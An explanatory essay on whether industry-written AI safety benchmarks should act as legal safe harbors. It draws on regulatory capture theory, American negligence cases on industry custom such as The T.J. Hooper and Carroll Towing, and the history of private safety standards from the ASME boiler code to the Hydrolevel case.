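# Industry-Written AI Safety Benchmarks as Legal Safe Harbors, and the Risk of Regulatory Capture

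## The question and its terms

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems write many of the tests that customers, governments and the public use to judge whether those systems are safe. They write some alone and others through consortia, which are organizations in which several companies, sometimes with academics and others, write tests or standards together. Legislators have begun to offer legal protection to firms that pass certain tests or follow certain published standards. These developments raise the questions of whether a company can escape liability for harm by passing a test it helped write, and who has a reason to fix the test if it turns out to be weak. The questions are timely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic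 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Benchmarks, standards and safe harbors

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of 1,000 requests for help with a crime, scored by the share that a chatbot refuses. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. If five experts spend a week trying to talk the same chatbot into helping them with a crime, they are running an evaluation but not a benchmark, because they have no fixed list of requests.

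A technical standard is a published, agreed way of making, testing or managing something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of the USB-C plug. An industry body publishes the specification, and any cable that follows it fits any socket that does. Other standards describe how a company should manage its work, such as information security. Private bodies write most standards, and firms can ignore them unless a law or contract requires compliance.

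A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that hosts its users' videos does not owe damages for pirated ones if it takes them down promptly when the copyright owner complains and meets a few other conditions. In a safe harbor for AI safety, the condition would be passing a test or meeting a standard.

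### What passing a test can do in court

If a chatbot's advice injures a user, the user may sue the developer for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The developer may respond that its chatbot passed the industry's safety test. The strength of this defense depends on the legal effect that a court or statute gives to passing the test.

| Effect of passing | What happens to the user's claim |
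|---|---|
| None | The court disregards the result. |
| Evidence of care | The jury may weigh the result, and may still find the developer careless. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court must accept that the developer took reasonable care until the user proves otherwise. |
| Affirmative defense | The developer defeats the claim if it proves that it passed and met any other conditions in the statute. |
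| Full immunity | The claim fails, however careless the developer was. |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the claim under state law. |

American negligence law ordinarily treats compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence of care. Compliance may count in a firm's favor, as Mueller and Yoo note, but it does not decide the case. Courts have been able to find a whole trade's practice too lax since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats without radios.

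The steps between the extremes are less even than they look in a table. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption of reasonable care may add little, or a great deal if the statute requires unusually strong proof to overcome it. An affirmative defense puts the burden of proof on the developer, but if the developer proves it, the plaintiff loses. Preemption is hard to place on the scale because Congress could make it depend on passing a test, or could block state claims even against firms that haven't passed one.

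Lawyers often describe the main difference as one between floors and ceilings. A standard is a floor if the law can require more, and a ceiling if compliance is enough to satisfy the law. A test is a floor if passing it is only evidence of reasonable care. If passing provides an affirmative defense or an immunity, the test becomes a ceiling, and the level of care that an injured person can insist on depends on how good the test is.

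### When a test becomes a shield

The worry about industry-written tests rests on three conditions:

1. The regulated firms control the test.
2. The law rewards passing it.
3. The test is hard to revise.

Regulatory capture is a serious risk when firms write the test, the law rewards passing it, and nobody outside the industry can replace it quickly. All three conditions are necessary. If firms write a weak test but the law gives it no weight, an injured user's lawyer can tell the jury that the test was weak. If a legislature attaches immunity to a test that independent scientists wrote, the test may still be poor, but the firms did not weaken it. And a weak test with a legal reward does limited damage if somebody outside the industry can replace it within months of finding the flaw. That power has to sit outside the industry because firms that can revise their own test quickly can loosen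 it as quickly as they tighten it.

A bad test may last because a statute names one edition of a standard, so that a new edition needs a new law, or because firms that have already paid to comply want to keep it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi thought in 1992 that the latter had happened with federal limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large firms had met the limits, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote this account in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* but doubt it, because rules also survive through inertia, the many points at which American lawmaking can stall, or public support. If anything, their objection broadens the worry about AI tests, since a protected test could become outdated without anyone scheming to keep it.

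### The case for industry-written tests

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards as a "second-best" arrangement that should be compared with real legislatures and agencies, not with an ideal regulator. Much of their argument is that the people who build and deploy AI systems know more than governments do, because they see the failures first and learn which remedies work. Governments can try to hire such people, but a new AI PhD can earn as much as $800,000 a year in the private sector, and expertise in medical AI is of limited use to an agency that also has to oversee self-driving cars.

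A safe harbor also makes the law more predictable. A law that punishes unsafe products without describing a safe one leaves firms to guess what counts as safe. Large companies can pay specialists to make that guess, while small ones may avoid AI altogether. A known test gives both a target. Legal credit for testing can also encourage firms to look for defects. Firms that fear lawsuits otherwise have some reason not to look too hard, because opposing lawyers can use a bad result as evidence.

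Standards bodies can also act faster than legislatures, because they can convene a new working group without waiting for legislation or worrying about a court challenge to their authority. European regulators spent over a year drafting the EU's AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve a particular use, and had to rework the draft after ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, reached 100 million users in two months. In California, a 2024 bill called SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with considerably less computation.

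Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. Standards bodies often recreate the slow procedures of government in order to look fair, and a standard written before anyone knows what works can give an illusion of safety. They also concede the danger of industry control, since large companies employ full-time standards staff, which few charities can afford. Even a consensus rule protects outsiders less than it might seem to, because consensus in standards work does not mean unanimity. If civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object, the body can still declare consensus, so long as nearly all the others agree and have made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants instead.

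On their account, private standards stay rigorous largely because of outside pressure from the threat of government intervention and from existing law, under which a careless developer can still lose in court. A strong safe harbor removes part of the liability on which this argument relies. The case for private standards therefore gives good support for treating compliance as evidence of care, but much weaker support for immunity.

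The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, trusts competition among private rule-makers. It argues that a rule-maker that vouched for unsafe models would lose credibility and then customers, much as insurers and credit-rating agencies stand to lose by bad judgment. But insurers and rating agencies have different incentives. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, while a credit-rating agency usually takes its fee from the company whose bonds it rates, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A private AI tester that depended on developers' fees would have the same reason to be lenient.

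### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation toward its interests and away from the public's. Accounts of the theory usually start with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture." Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ..."

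Stigler lists four things an industry can want from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is less attractive because every newcomer would take a share of it, so an industry with political power will usually try to keep newcomers out. In Stigler's best example, Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Voters put up with such rules because they cannot vote on each one, and following them all would take more effort than it is worth.

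Stigler's theory predicts rules that are too strict for outsiders. R Street applies it to AI with a model called "Bootleggers and Baptists," in which established firms side with sincere safety advocates to pass demanding laws that smaller rivals cannot afford to obey. Carpenter and Moss think the more common danger in recent decades has been corrosive capture, their term for firms getting rules weakened or left unenforced. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. An AI safety test that was expensive to run and easy to pass could burden smaller rivals and weaken regulation at the same time.

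Carpenter and Moss also set a demanding standard of proof. Capture, in their definition, means that regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
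- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A seat on the committee does not prove capture by this standard, and neither does a rule that happens to suit the firms. Even a damning document may not prove it. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the industry's new federal regulator, because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and satisfied the public's demand for control. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss argue that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

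They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. An industry-shaped AI test could be weakly captured and worth keeping, but that depends partly on the legal reward attached to it. A mediocre test that takes nothing from injured people may be better than no test, but it may be worse than none if it comes with immunity.

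AI has the features that make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, highly concentrated resources, and an information gap between industry and regulators. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Act relies unusually heavily on industry self-regulation compared with earlier European product law. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, these conditions amount to a motive and an opportunity for capture.

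### What policy experts reported

The closest evidence of what AI companies actually do comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February of that year. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of whom were in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI.

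Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, mainly lobbying, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Companies' management of information, such as withholding details of how they train their models, came up in nine. Policymakers' deference to the status of technology executives and engineers came up in seven, and influence over the media also in seven.

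Wei and colleagues describe choosing what to measure as a form of agenda-setting. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, though it covers very little of the harm. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have more statistics and can always produce others. The staffer also suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing more. Some interviewees thought private standards bodies were also open to capture because industry can send more people to them, and one suspected companies of deliberately slowing those bodies down.

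Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, so their worry was closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's version. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured.

The study cannot settle whether they were right. Its sample was small and not random, and a prepared list may prompt people to name what is on it. The study counted the interviews in which interviewees treated a channel as important. It did not measure how often companies use that channel or whether it has changed a rule. At the time, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing a law on general-purpose AI, so there was little finished regulation to examine. The interviewees also did not agree on what the public interest is, and they named 14 goals for AI regulation. That difficulty is smaller for a safety test than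 for AI policy as a whole. Preventing harm was a goal in 15 of the 17 interviews, and researchers can at least compare what a safety test measures with the harm it is supposed to prevent.

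## Industry custom in negligence cases, 1880s to 1940s

Companies sued for injuring someone have long argued that they only did what every other firm in their trade did. Industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do, is like an industry-written AI benchmark in that the firms themselves decide what it requires. American courts in the late 19th century disagreed about how much following custom should protect a defendant, with answers ranging from completely to not at all.

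### Titus, Mayhew and Holmes's rule

Pennsylvania's highest court came close to giving complete protection to defendants who followed industry custom. The Bradford railroad, which ran on narrow-gauge track, regularly carried car bodies built for wider track by lifting them onto narrow-gauge trucks, the wheeled frames under a rail car. Where a body did not fit its truck, workers put hardwood blocks in the gap and fastened them with telegraph wire. A brakeman died after one of these cars began to wobble, and a jury awarded $5,325, according to Casebriefs' *Titus v. Bradford, B. & K. R. Co.*, a summary for law students. In *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), Justice Mitchell threw out the award.

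The family's own witnesses testified that such loads were routine, and none called the practice dangerous, though one "had his doubts." At least two other narrow-gauge railroads did the same. That evidence was enough to decide the case, but Mitchell added that proof of danger would have made no difference. He said the "unbending test of negligence" for methods, machinery and appliances was the ordinary usage of the business. A jury could judge how one person had behaved, he reasoned, but if it could condemn the usual way of working, it would in effect "dictate the customs or control the business of the community." The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania relied on this passage in 1891, in a case about a man who died after 17 years in the same job, and the Superior Court of Pennsylvania treated the rule as binding in 1897.

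Maine's highest court had already gone to the other extreme. Mayhew, a contractor, was breaking rock in a side tunnel 270 feet down the Sullivan Mining Company's shaft, and reached the work by a platform. In December 1881 the company cut a ladder-hole three feet long and a little over two feet wide in the platform. It put up no rail or light and gave no warning, and Mayhew fell 35 feet. At trial the company wanted to ask an experienced miner whether he had ever seen a railing around a ladder-hole underground, but the judge did not allow it.

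Mitchell let custom decide his case, but in *Mayhew v. Sullivan Mining Co.* (1884) Justice Barrows agreed with the trial judge that the jury should not hear evidence of it. He reasoned that even if every mine had always cut unguarded holes in this way, that would not tend to show that the company had been prudent. Ordinary care is the care that prudent people take, and "custom" and "average" had "no proper place in its definition."

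The facts explain some of this disagreement, and each judge announced a broader rule than his case needed. The brakeman in Pennsylvania had worked on those trains for five or six months, and before that on the hoist that moved the car bodies, so Mitchell could give a second reason for the decision, that the brakeman had knowingly accepted the risk. Mayhew had no way of knowing about the hole. Barrows also doubted that the custom existed. Other mines may have had ladder-holes without railings, but the company probably could not have named one that cut such a hole in a working platform and told nobody.

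The U.S. Supreme Court took a position between the two in 1903. Behymer, a brakeman who had worked for a Texas railroad for about three months, climbed onto some ice-covered freight cars on the conductor's orders to release the brakes. The engine picked up the cars and then stopped suddenly. The jerk threw him off balance, a projecting nail caught his trousers, and he fell between the cars. The railroad argued that its liability should depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual way.

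In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903), Justice Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. He thought the point hardly needed discussion. Some jolting is normal on a freight train, but a jury could still find that the crew should have stopped gently when they knew a man was standing on an icy roof.

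Custom is therefore only evidence, and it can count against a person who departs from it as well as for one who follows it. In *Aldrich v. Monroe* (1880), a New Hampshire case about chaining the wheels of a loaded wagon, Justice Allen had treated a departure from a known local custom as evidence of carelessness.

### The T.J. Hooper

The best-known case on industry custom began on March 7, 1928, when the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for ports to the north, each towing three coal barges in a line. Four other tugs with three loaded barges left the Virginia Capes that afternoon, and on March 8 all four put into the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* passed it around midnight in fair weather. By noon the next day they were in a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each line began to leak, its pumps failed, and it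 sank on March 10 after the tugs had taken off the crew.

The owners of the coal and the owner of the barges blamed the tugs. The barges were in poor condition (before it sailed, one had been leaking a foot or more a day), and the courts divided the loss between the barge owner and the tug owner. The tugs' share of the blame depended on radio. A government station at Arlington broadcast a weather forecast every morning and evening. The morning forecast on March 8 was for increasing easterly winds, and the evening forecast was for "fresh to strong" easterly winds. Both tugs had their captains' own receivers, but the *Hooper*'s was practically useless and the *Montrose*'s was a homemade set in poor order.

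Judge Coxe tried *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* (1931) and did not fault the captains' seamanship. The barometer had been normal on the evening of March 8, and the only worrying sign in the sky was a ring around the moon. Three of the captains who had taken shelter testified, and Coxe concluded that none of them would have stopped without the radio reports. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he "certainly" would have gone in if he had heard the reports. The negligence claim therefore had to fail unless the tug owner had a duty to provide working radios.

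No statute imposed that duty. The federal radio law covered steamers licensed to carry, or carrying, fifty or more people. Coxe based the duty on custom. The captain of the *Menominee*, a witness for the tugs, had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe thought their use amounted "almost to a universal practice." On this view, the tug owner lost because it had not followed the custom of its own trade. Mitchell's rule would probably have led to the same result.

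The tug owner appealed, and Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, upheld the decision for a different reason. Hand did not accept that there was a custom. Many tugs had radios aboard, but only one line supplied them, and the other owners left that to their crews, so the tug owner could argue that it had done what most owners did. Hand wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt "new and available devices." An industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages." He held that courts ultimately decide what care is required, and that some precautions are so imperative that an entire industry's neglect of them is no excuse.

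Hand gave practical reasons for requiring a radio. An adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable if maintained. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could hardly maneuver, so it needed warning of bad weather more than other ships did, and it had no other way to get one. Some owners and captains had thought radios necessary, and Hand thought they were right and the others were "too slack."

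Hand's famous sentence about a calling and its tests went further than the decision required. He had found "no custom at all," since some tugs had receivers and some did not, so the court was not overriding a universal practice. The court decided only that a firm can be at fault for lacking a cheap and useful device that part of its trade already uses. Mitchell's rule would have protected the tug owner on Hand's version of the facts, because it depended on whether a device was in general use.

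Hand may also have been wrong about the facts. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) reports that several scholars went back to the case record and concluded that at least 90% of East Coast tugs had radios. In Coxe's opinion, however, that figure comes from one captain's testimony and includes radios that captains had bought for themselves. Coxe also contradicts himself about the *Menominee*, saying first that its radio belonged to the company and a few lines later that it belonged to the captain. Both judges may have been describing a fleet in which most tugs had radios but few owners had paid for them. If Coxe described the custom more accurately, the defendant in the leading case against the custom defense had failed to follow custom.

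Custom is still relevant under *The T.J. Hooper*. Hand accepted that a trade's usages could be persuasive, and cited *Behymer* with approval. Hemel nevertheless reads the case as rejecting the custom defense outright, but notes that later courts have generally not gone so far. A federal appeals court citing Hand in 2002 described industry custom as "only some evidence of what is reasonable," because an entire industry may be negligent. Courts have deferred much more to the customs of doctors. They later had to decide whether a written standard deserves more weight than an unwritten custom.

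### The Hand formula

In 1932 Hand wrote that courts must decide what care requires, but he offered no general method. He gave one 15 years later in another case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, who looked after it, had gone ashore the evening before and had not come back. If his absence was careless, the barge's owner would bear part of the loss from the sinking.

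Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reviewed a century of decisions about unattended boats and found no general rule. The answer depended on the probability that the boat would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The burden includes the bargee's loss of freedom as well as money. He must be able to go ashore sometimes, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison." Hand did not put numbers into the formula. The court thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse, because the wartime harbor was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. It left open whether he had to be there at night. If the custom in the harbor was to go ashore then, Hand wrote, that might be a situation "where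 custom should control." Although he also wrote that a calling may never set its own tests, he was prepared to let custom settle some questions.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose ten companies sell chatbots that give advice about medicines, and none of them tests for dangerous drug combinations. The test would cost each company $200,000 a year and would lower its yearly chance of causing $5 million in harm from 10% to 2%. That reduction of 8 percentage points would prevent an average of 0.08 × $5 million = $400,000 of harm a year, twice the cost of the test. A company that skips the test is therefore negligent under the formula, even though the other nine skip it too.

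In a lawsuit over one of these chatbots, the company would win under Mitchell's rule because it followed the ordinary usage of its business. Under Holmes's rule, it could tell the jury that nobody runs the test, but the jury could still find the company negligent. The formula can also favor a defendant that does less than its competitors. If the test cost $500,000, a company could reasonably skip it even if a cautious rival ran it. Hand's 1932 remark that the tugs with radios "were right" therefore seems a little hasty.

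In a real case nobody would have such precise numbers. The probability of harm is especially hard to estimate for a new product, which has had little time to cause accidents. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep custom as evidence. If experienced firms with money at stake have all decided against a precaution, they may know something about its costs that a jury does not.

### Epstein's defense of custom

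The legal scholar Richard Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, defended custom and, in a phrase that Hemel quotes, dismissed Hand's opinion as "a populist manifesto for the tort law." His argument is strongest where the injured party had a contract with the defendant. If a radio would save a barge owner more in lost barges than it costs the tug owner to install, the barge owner should be willing to pay extra for a tug that has one, and a tug owner can profit by offering it. If no tug has a radio after several years, the customers have presumably decided it is not worth the price. A court that requires radios then makes them pay for something they turned down.

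William Landes and Richard Posner had made much the same point about *The T.J. Hooper* in 1987. If a safety device costs much less than it is worth to the customer, they wrote, "it is impossible to understand why the device is not customary." Posner, a federal judge, returned to the argument in the 1993 case *Rodi Yachts*. He reasoned that where the potential victims are the industry's own customers, negligence law mainly serves to make firms meet the customary standard, because the market has already fixed it. The barge owner in *The T.J. Hooper* was such a customer. It had a towing contract with the tug owner and could in principle have asked for working radios.

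This argument assumes that somebody knows what the precaution is worth. Hemel uses a simple model to show why a sensible industry might not find out. A tug and its tow are worth 1,000, and the chance of losing them without a radio is 1 in 100, so the expected loss is 10. A radio costs 7 and will reduce the expected loss by either 9 or 1. The owner thinks these equally likely, which makes the average benefit 5, so the owner does not buy the radio. A study costing 2 would show which figure is right. An owner who knew the answer would face a cost of 8 if radios work well (7 for the radio and 1 in remaining losses) and 10 if they do not, or 9 on average. The study would therefore save the owner 1, which is less than it costs. Three owners who shared a study would save 3 between them, which is more than it costs, but each would rather let somebody else pay for it and then copy the result.

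Hemel thinks lawsuits can fill this gap. After an accident, both sides have a reason to pay for evidence about whether the precaution was worth taking, and a published judgment makes the answer available to the whole trade. If a defendant can end the case by proving it followed custom, neither side has much reason to look for that evidence. The same would be true of a safe harbor in which passing a test ends the case.

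Customers also cannot bargain over dangers they do not know about. Mayhew had a written contract with the mining company, but he could not have negotiated over a hole the company cut without telling him. Epstein's argument therefore works best for repeat customers who understand the risk, such as a shipping firm that hires tugs every month. It is less convincing for someone who asks a chatbot about medicines and does not know how often it is wrong.

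The argument largely fails when the victims are people who never deal with the firm. Injuring them loses the firm no customers and does not force it to lower its price, so the whole industry can keep skipping a worthwhile precaution. Posner accepted this in *Rodi Yachts*, calling Hand's rule "obviously sound" where the industry has no actual or potential contract with the victims. If the chatbots in the invented example helped fraudsters instead of giving bad advice to patients, each company would save $200,000 a year by skipping the test, while people outside the market lost $400,000.

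In *Clapp v. Young* (1843), which Hand cited in *Carroll Towing*, a court refused to let custom excuse this kind of harm. A schooner broke from her moorings during a gale in Provincetown Harbor, Massachusetts, and ran down another ship. Her owners had left nobody on board, as was the custom in that harbor, but the court held them liable. That custom was easier to defend than most customs that endanger strangers, because the shipowners who moored there both ran the risk and saved the cost of a watchman. A fraud victim who has never used a chatbot saves nothing when the chatbot's developer skips a test.

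## Who writes safety standards: private bodies from the 1880s to the 1990s

A written standard can require more than industry custom does, because a group of people chooses its requirements. In the United States, those people have usually belonged to private bodies, and governments have then copied their standards into law.

### The boiler code

Steam boilers exploded 170 times in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to a boiler insurer's records published in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* in March 1881. Also in 1880, a group of machine builders and inventors founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in New York. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the society's first decade, and that about 100,000 were in service by the decade's end. On average, at least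 one boiler in 500 therefore exploded each year. Owners had a reason to take the risk, because higher pressure got more work out of the same boiler. The typical pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, injured 117 and flattened the building. A five-person board then drafted a short set of boiler rules, which the state legislature endorsed. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) dates the idea of a national code to 1911. It published the first edition, 114 small pages long, in 1915.

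Opposition to the code indicates that it went beyond existing trade practice, since firms do not usually fight this hard against rules they already follow. Some boilermakers objected to limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of underhanded dealing and of trying to sabotage his company.

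By 1982, 46 states had adopted the code, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). In Maine, a 1957 bill called *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* required the state's boiler rules to follow ASME's code "as nearly as practicable," along with the amendments and interpretations that the society's council approved. Under that wording, a private body could change what state law required by interpreting its own code.

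ASME describes the safety record of equipment built to the code as outstanding, but it gives no count of explosions after 1915 to compare with the counts from the 1880s. Boilers certainly became safer, and a disaster like Brockton's would now be extraordinary. The code was one of several reasons. Metals and welding also improved, insurers inspected boilers, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines.

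An earlier case, steamboats on western rivers, shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Boiler explosions led Congress to pass safety laws in 1838 and 1852. The yearly figures in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) average 4.4 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1825–29, 0.8 in 1848–52 and 0.2 in 1853–57. The second law had a dramatic initial effect, but the rate had already fallen by about four-fifths by then. By 1850 many boats had pumps that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat stood at a dock, where most explosions happened. The paper suggests that the federal government may have done more for safety by paying for research than by regulating. In the 1830s the government funded a team that blew up test boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia and disproved several popular theories about why boilers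 burst.

### Insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

*Scientific American* used the records of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866. The insurer had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, so it inspected boilers and told owners how to build and maintain them. The company, now called HSB, says its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the usual specifications for boilers.

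Fire insurers did something similar with electricity. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, used insurers' money to set up a testing laboratory there, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Electric lighting was new, bad wiring started fires, and the insurers paid for the damage. An insurer could not test every lamp and switch in the buildings it covered, and had little reason to pay alone for results that its competitors could use. Sharing a laboratory solved this problem, the same one that stopped the tug owners in Hemel's example from paying for a study of radios.

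Manufacturers later replaced insurers in paying UL to test products, which made UL less independent of the firms it judged. They had good reason to pay because private decisions can make a voluntary code hard to ignore, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Laboratories such as UL normally would not approve an electrical product that failed the National Electrical Code. Many insurers would not cover a building that departed from the code, and many inspectors and contractors would not use a product outside it. A manufacturer could therefore lose most of its market even in a state that had never made the code law.

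### How a consensus standard comes about

Most American safety standards come from what their writers call a consensus process. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits other standards bodies, sets the general rules. Details vary, but the usual steps are these:

1. Somebody proposes a new rule or a change to an old one. Anyone may do this, and it costs little to send in a proposal. A persuasive one needs test results, which manufacturers have and injured customers usually do not.
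2. A committee considers the proposal. Its members represent different interests, such as manufacturers, users, insurers and inspectors, and on a safety committee no single interest should normally hold more than a third of the seats. The members are volunteers, and more than 800 of them work on the boiler code at any one time. Most need an employer who will pay for their time and travel, so consumers' seats are hard to fill.
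3. The committee votes, often by written ballot, and a bare majority is usually not enough. Casting a vote is cheap, but a member without technical staff may need days to understand the draft.
4. The standards body publishes the draft for comment, and the committee has to consider each objection and answer it. Anyone can write a letter. A large firm can also send an engineer's report on every clause, and can keep doing so if it would like to delay the rule.
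5. Someone who still objects can appeal, first within the standards body and then to ANSI. This takes knowledge of the procedures and often a lawyer. ANSI's panels look at whether the body followed its procedures, not at whether the standard is safe enough.
6. The body revises the standard on a schedule. ANSI expects a review about every five years, and the National Electrical Code has a new edition every three. Someone who wants to keep a rule strict has to come back each time, which is easiest for a company with permanent standards staff.

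A mature standard can grow so long that even reading it becomes a specialist's job. The 2001 edition of the boiler code had more than 16,000 pages, each over twice the size of a page in the first edition.

The limit on seats is the main protection against control by one industry, but it is weaker than it looks because the "users" of boilers or electrical conduit are mostly companies too, and they may care more about price than about the safety of people nearby. Not every body has such a limit. Mueller and Yoo point out that some standards bodies are consortia made up mostly of companies, and that each body has its own rules on who may take part and vote.

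AI tests often have the prestige of this process without having gone through it. Abdu and Jacobs argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026) that AI companies describe benchmarks and evaluations in the language of standards, which makes the companies' own expertise look like a legitimate basis for policy.

### Hydrolevel and the committee's letter

Committees also interpret their standards after publishing them, and one interpretation led to a Supreme Court case. The case concerned low-water fuel cut-offs, which stop the fuel to a boiler before the water gets dangerously low. McDonnell & Miller, a Chicago company, had dominated the market for decades with a float-operated device. In 1965 a small rival, Hydrolevel, began selling one that used an electrode. Surges in the boiling water kept triggering the electrode when there was still plenty of water, so Hydrolevel added a delay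 of 60 to 90 seconds. In early 1971 an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, decided to switch to Hydrolevel's device.

ASME's boiler code required a boiler to have a cut-off that stopped the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. John James, McDonnell & Miller's vice president for research, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this rule. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, described what they did in *Hydrolevel Corporation v. the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981).

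In March 1971 James, Hardin and two other McDonnell & Miller executives agreed to ask ASME whether the code allowed a time delay. James and Hardin drafted the letter to get the answer no, and the company's sales chief signed it. An ASME employee forwarded it to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee. The society's procedures let him answer without consulting anyone if he treated the question as routine. Hardin therefore wrote the reply himself, and it went out on ASME's stationery with the employee's signature.

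In the reply, Hardin wrote that a delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level. This was misleading, because a cut-off mounted high enough on the boiler can wait a minute and still act in time. McDonnell & Miller put the reply in a booklet that taught its salesmen how to beat the competition, and copies soon reached customers.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter in January 1972 from a former customer, and complained. James had become the subcommittee's chairman by the time it discussed the complaint, but he stepped aside for that discussion. In June ASME wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but many customers continued to believe that it did. James's part in drafting the original question became known only in March 1975, when he told a Senate subcommittee about it and admitted that he had destroyed his correspondence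 with Hardin. Hydrolevel sued that August. In early 1979 it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit, for $86,000.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, but ASME went to trial. The jury put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and tripled the rest, as antitrust law provides, for an award of $7.5 million. The Second Circuit agreed that ASME was liable but ordered a new trial on the amount. In 1982, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. ASME later settled for $4.75 million.

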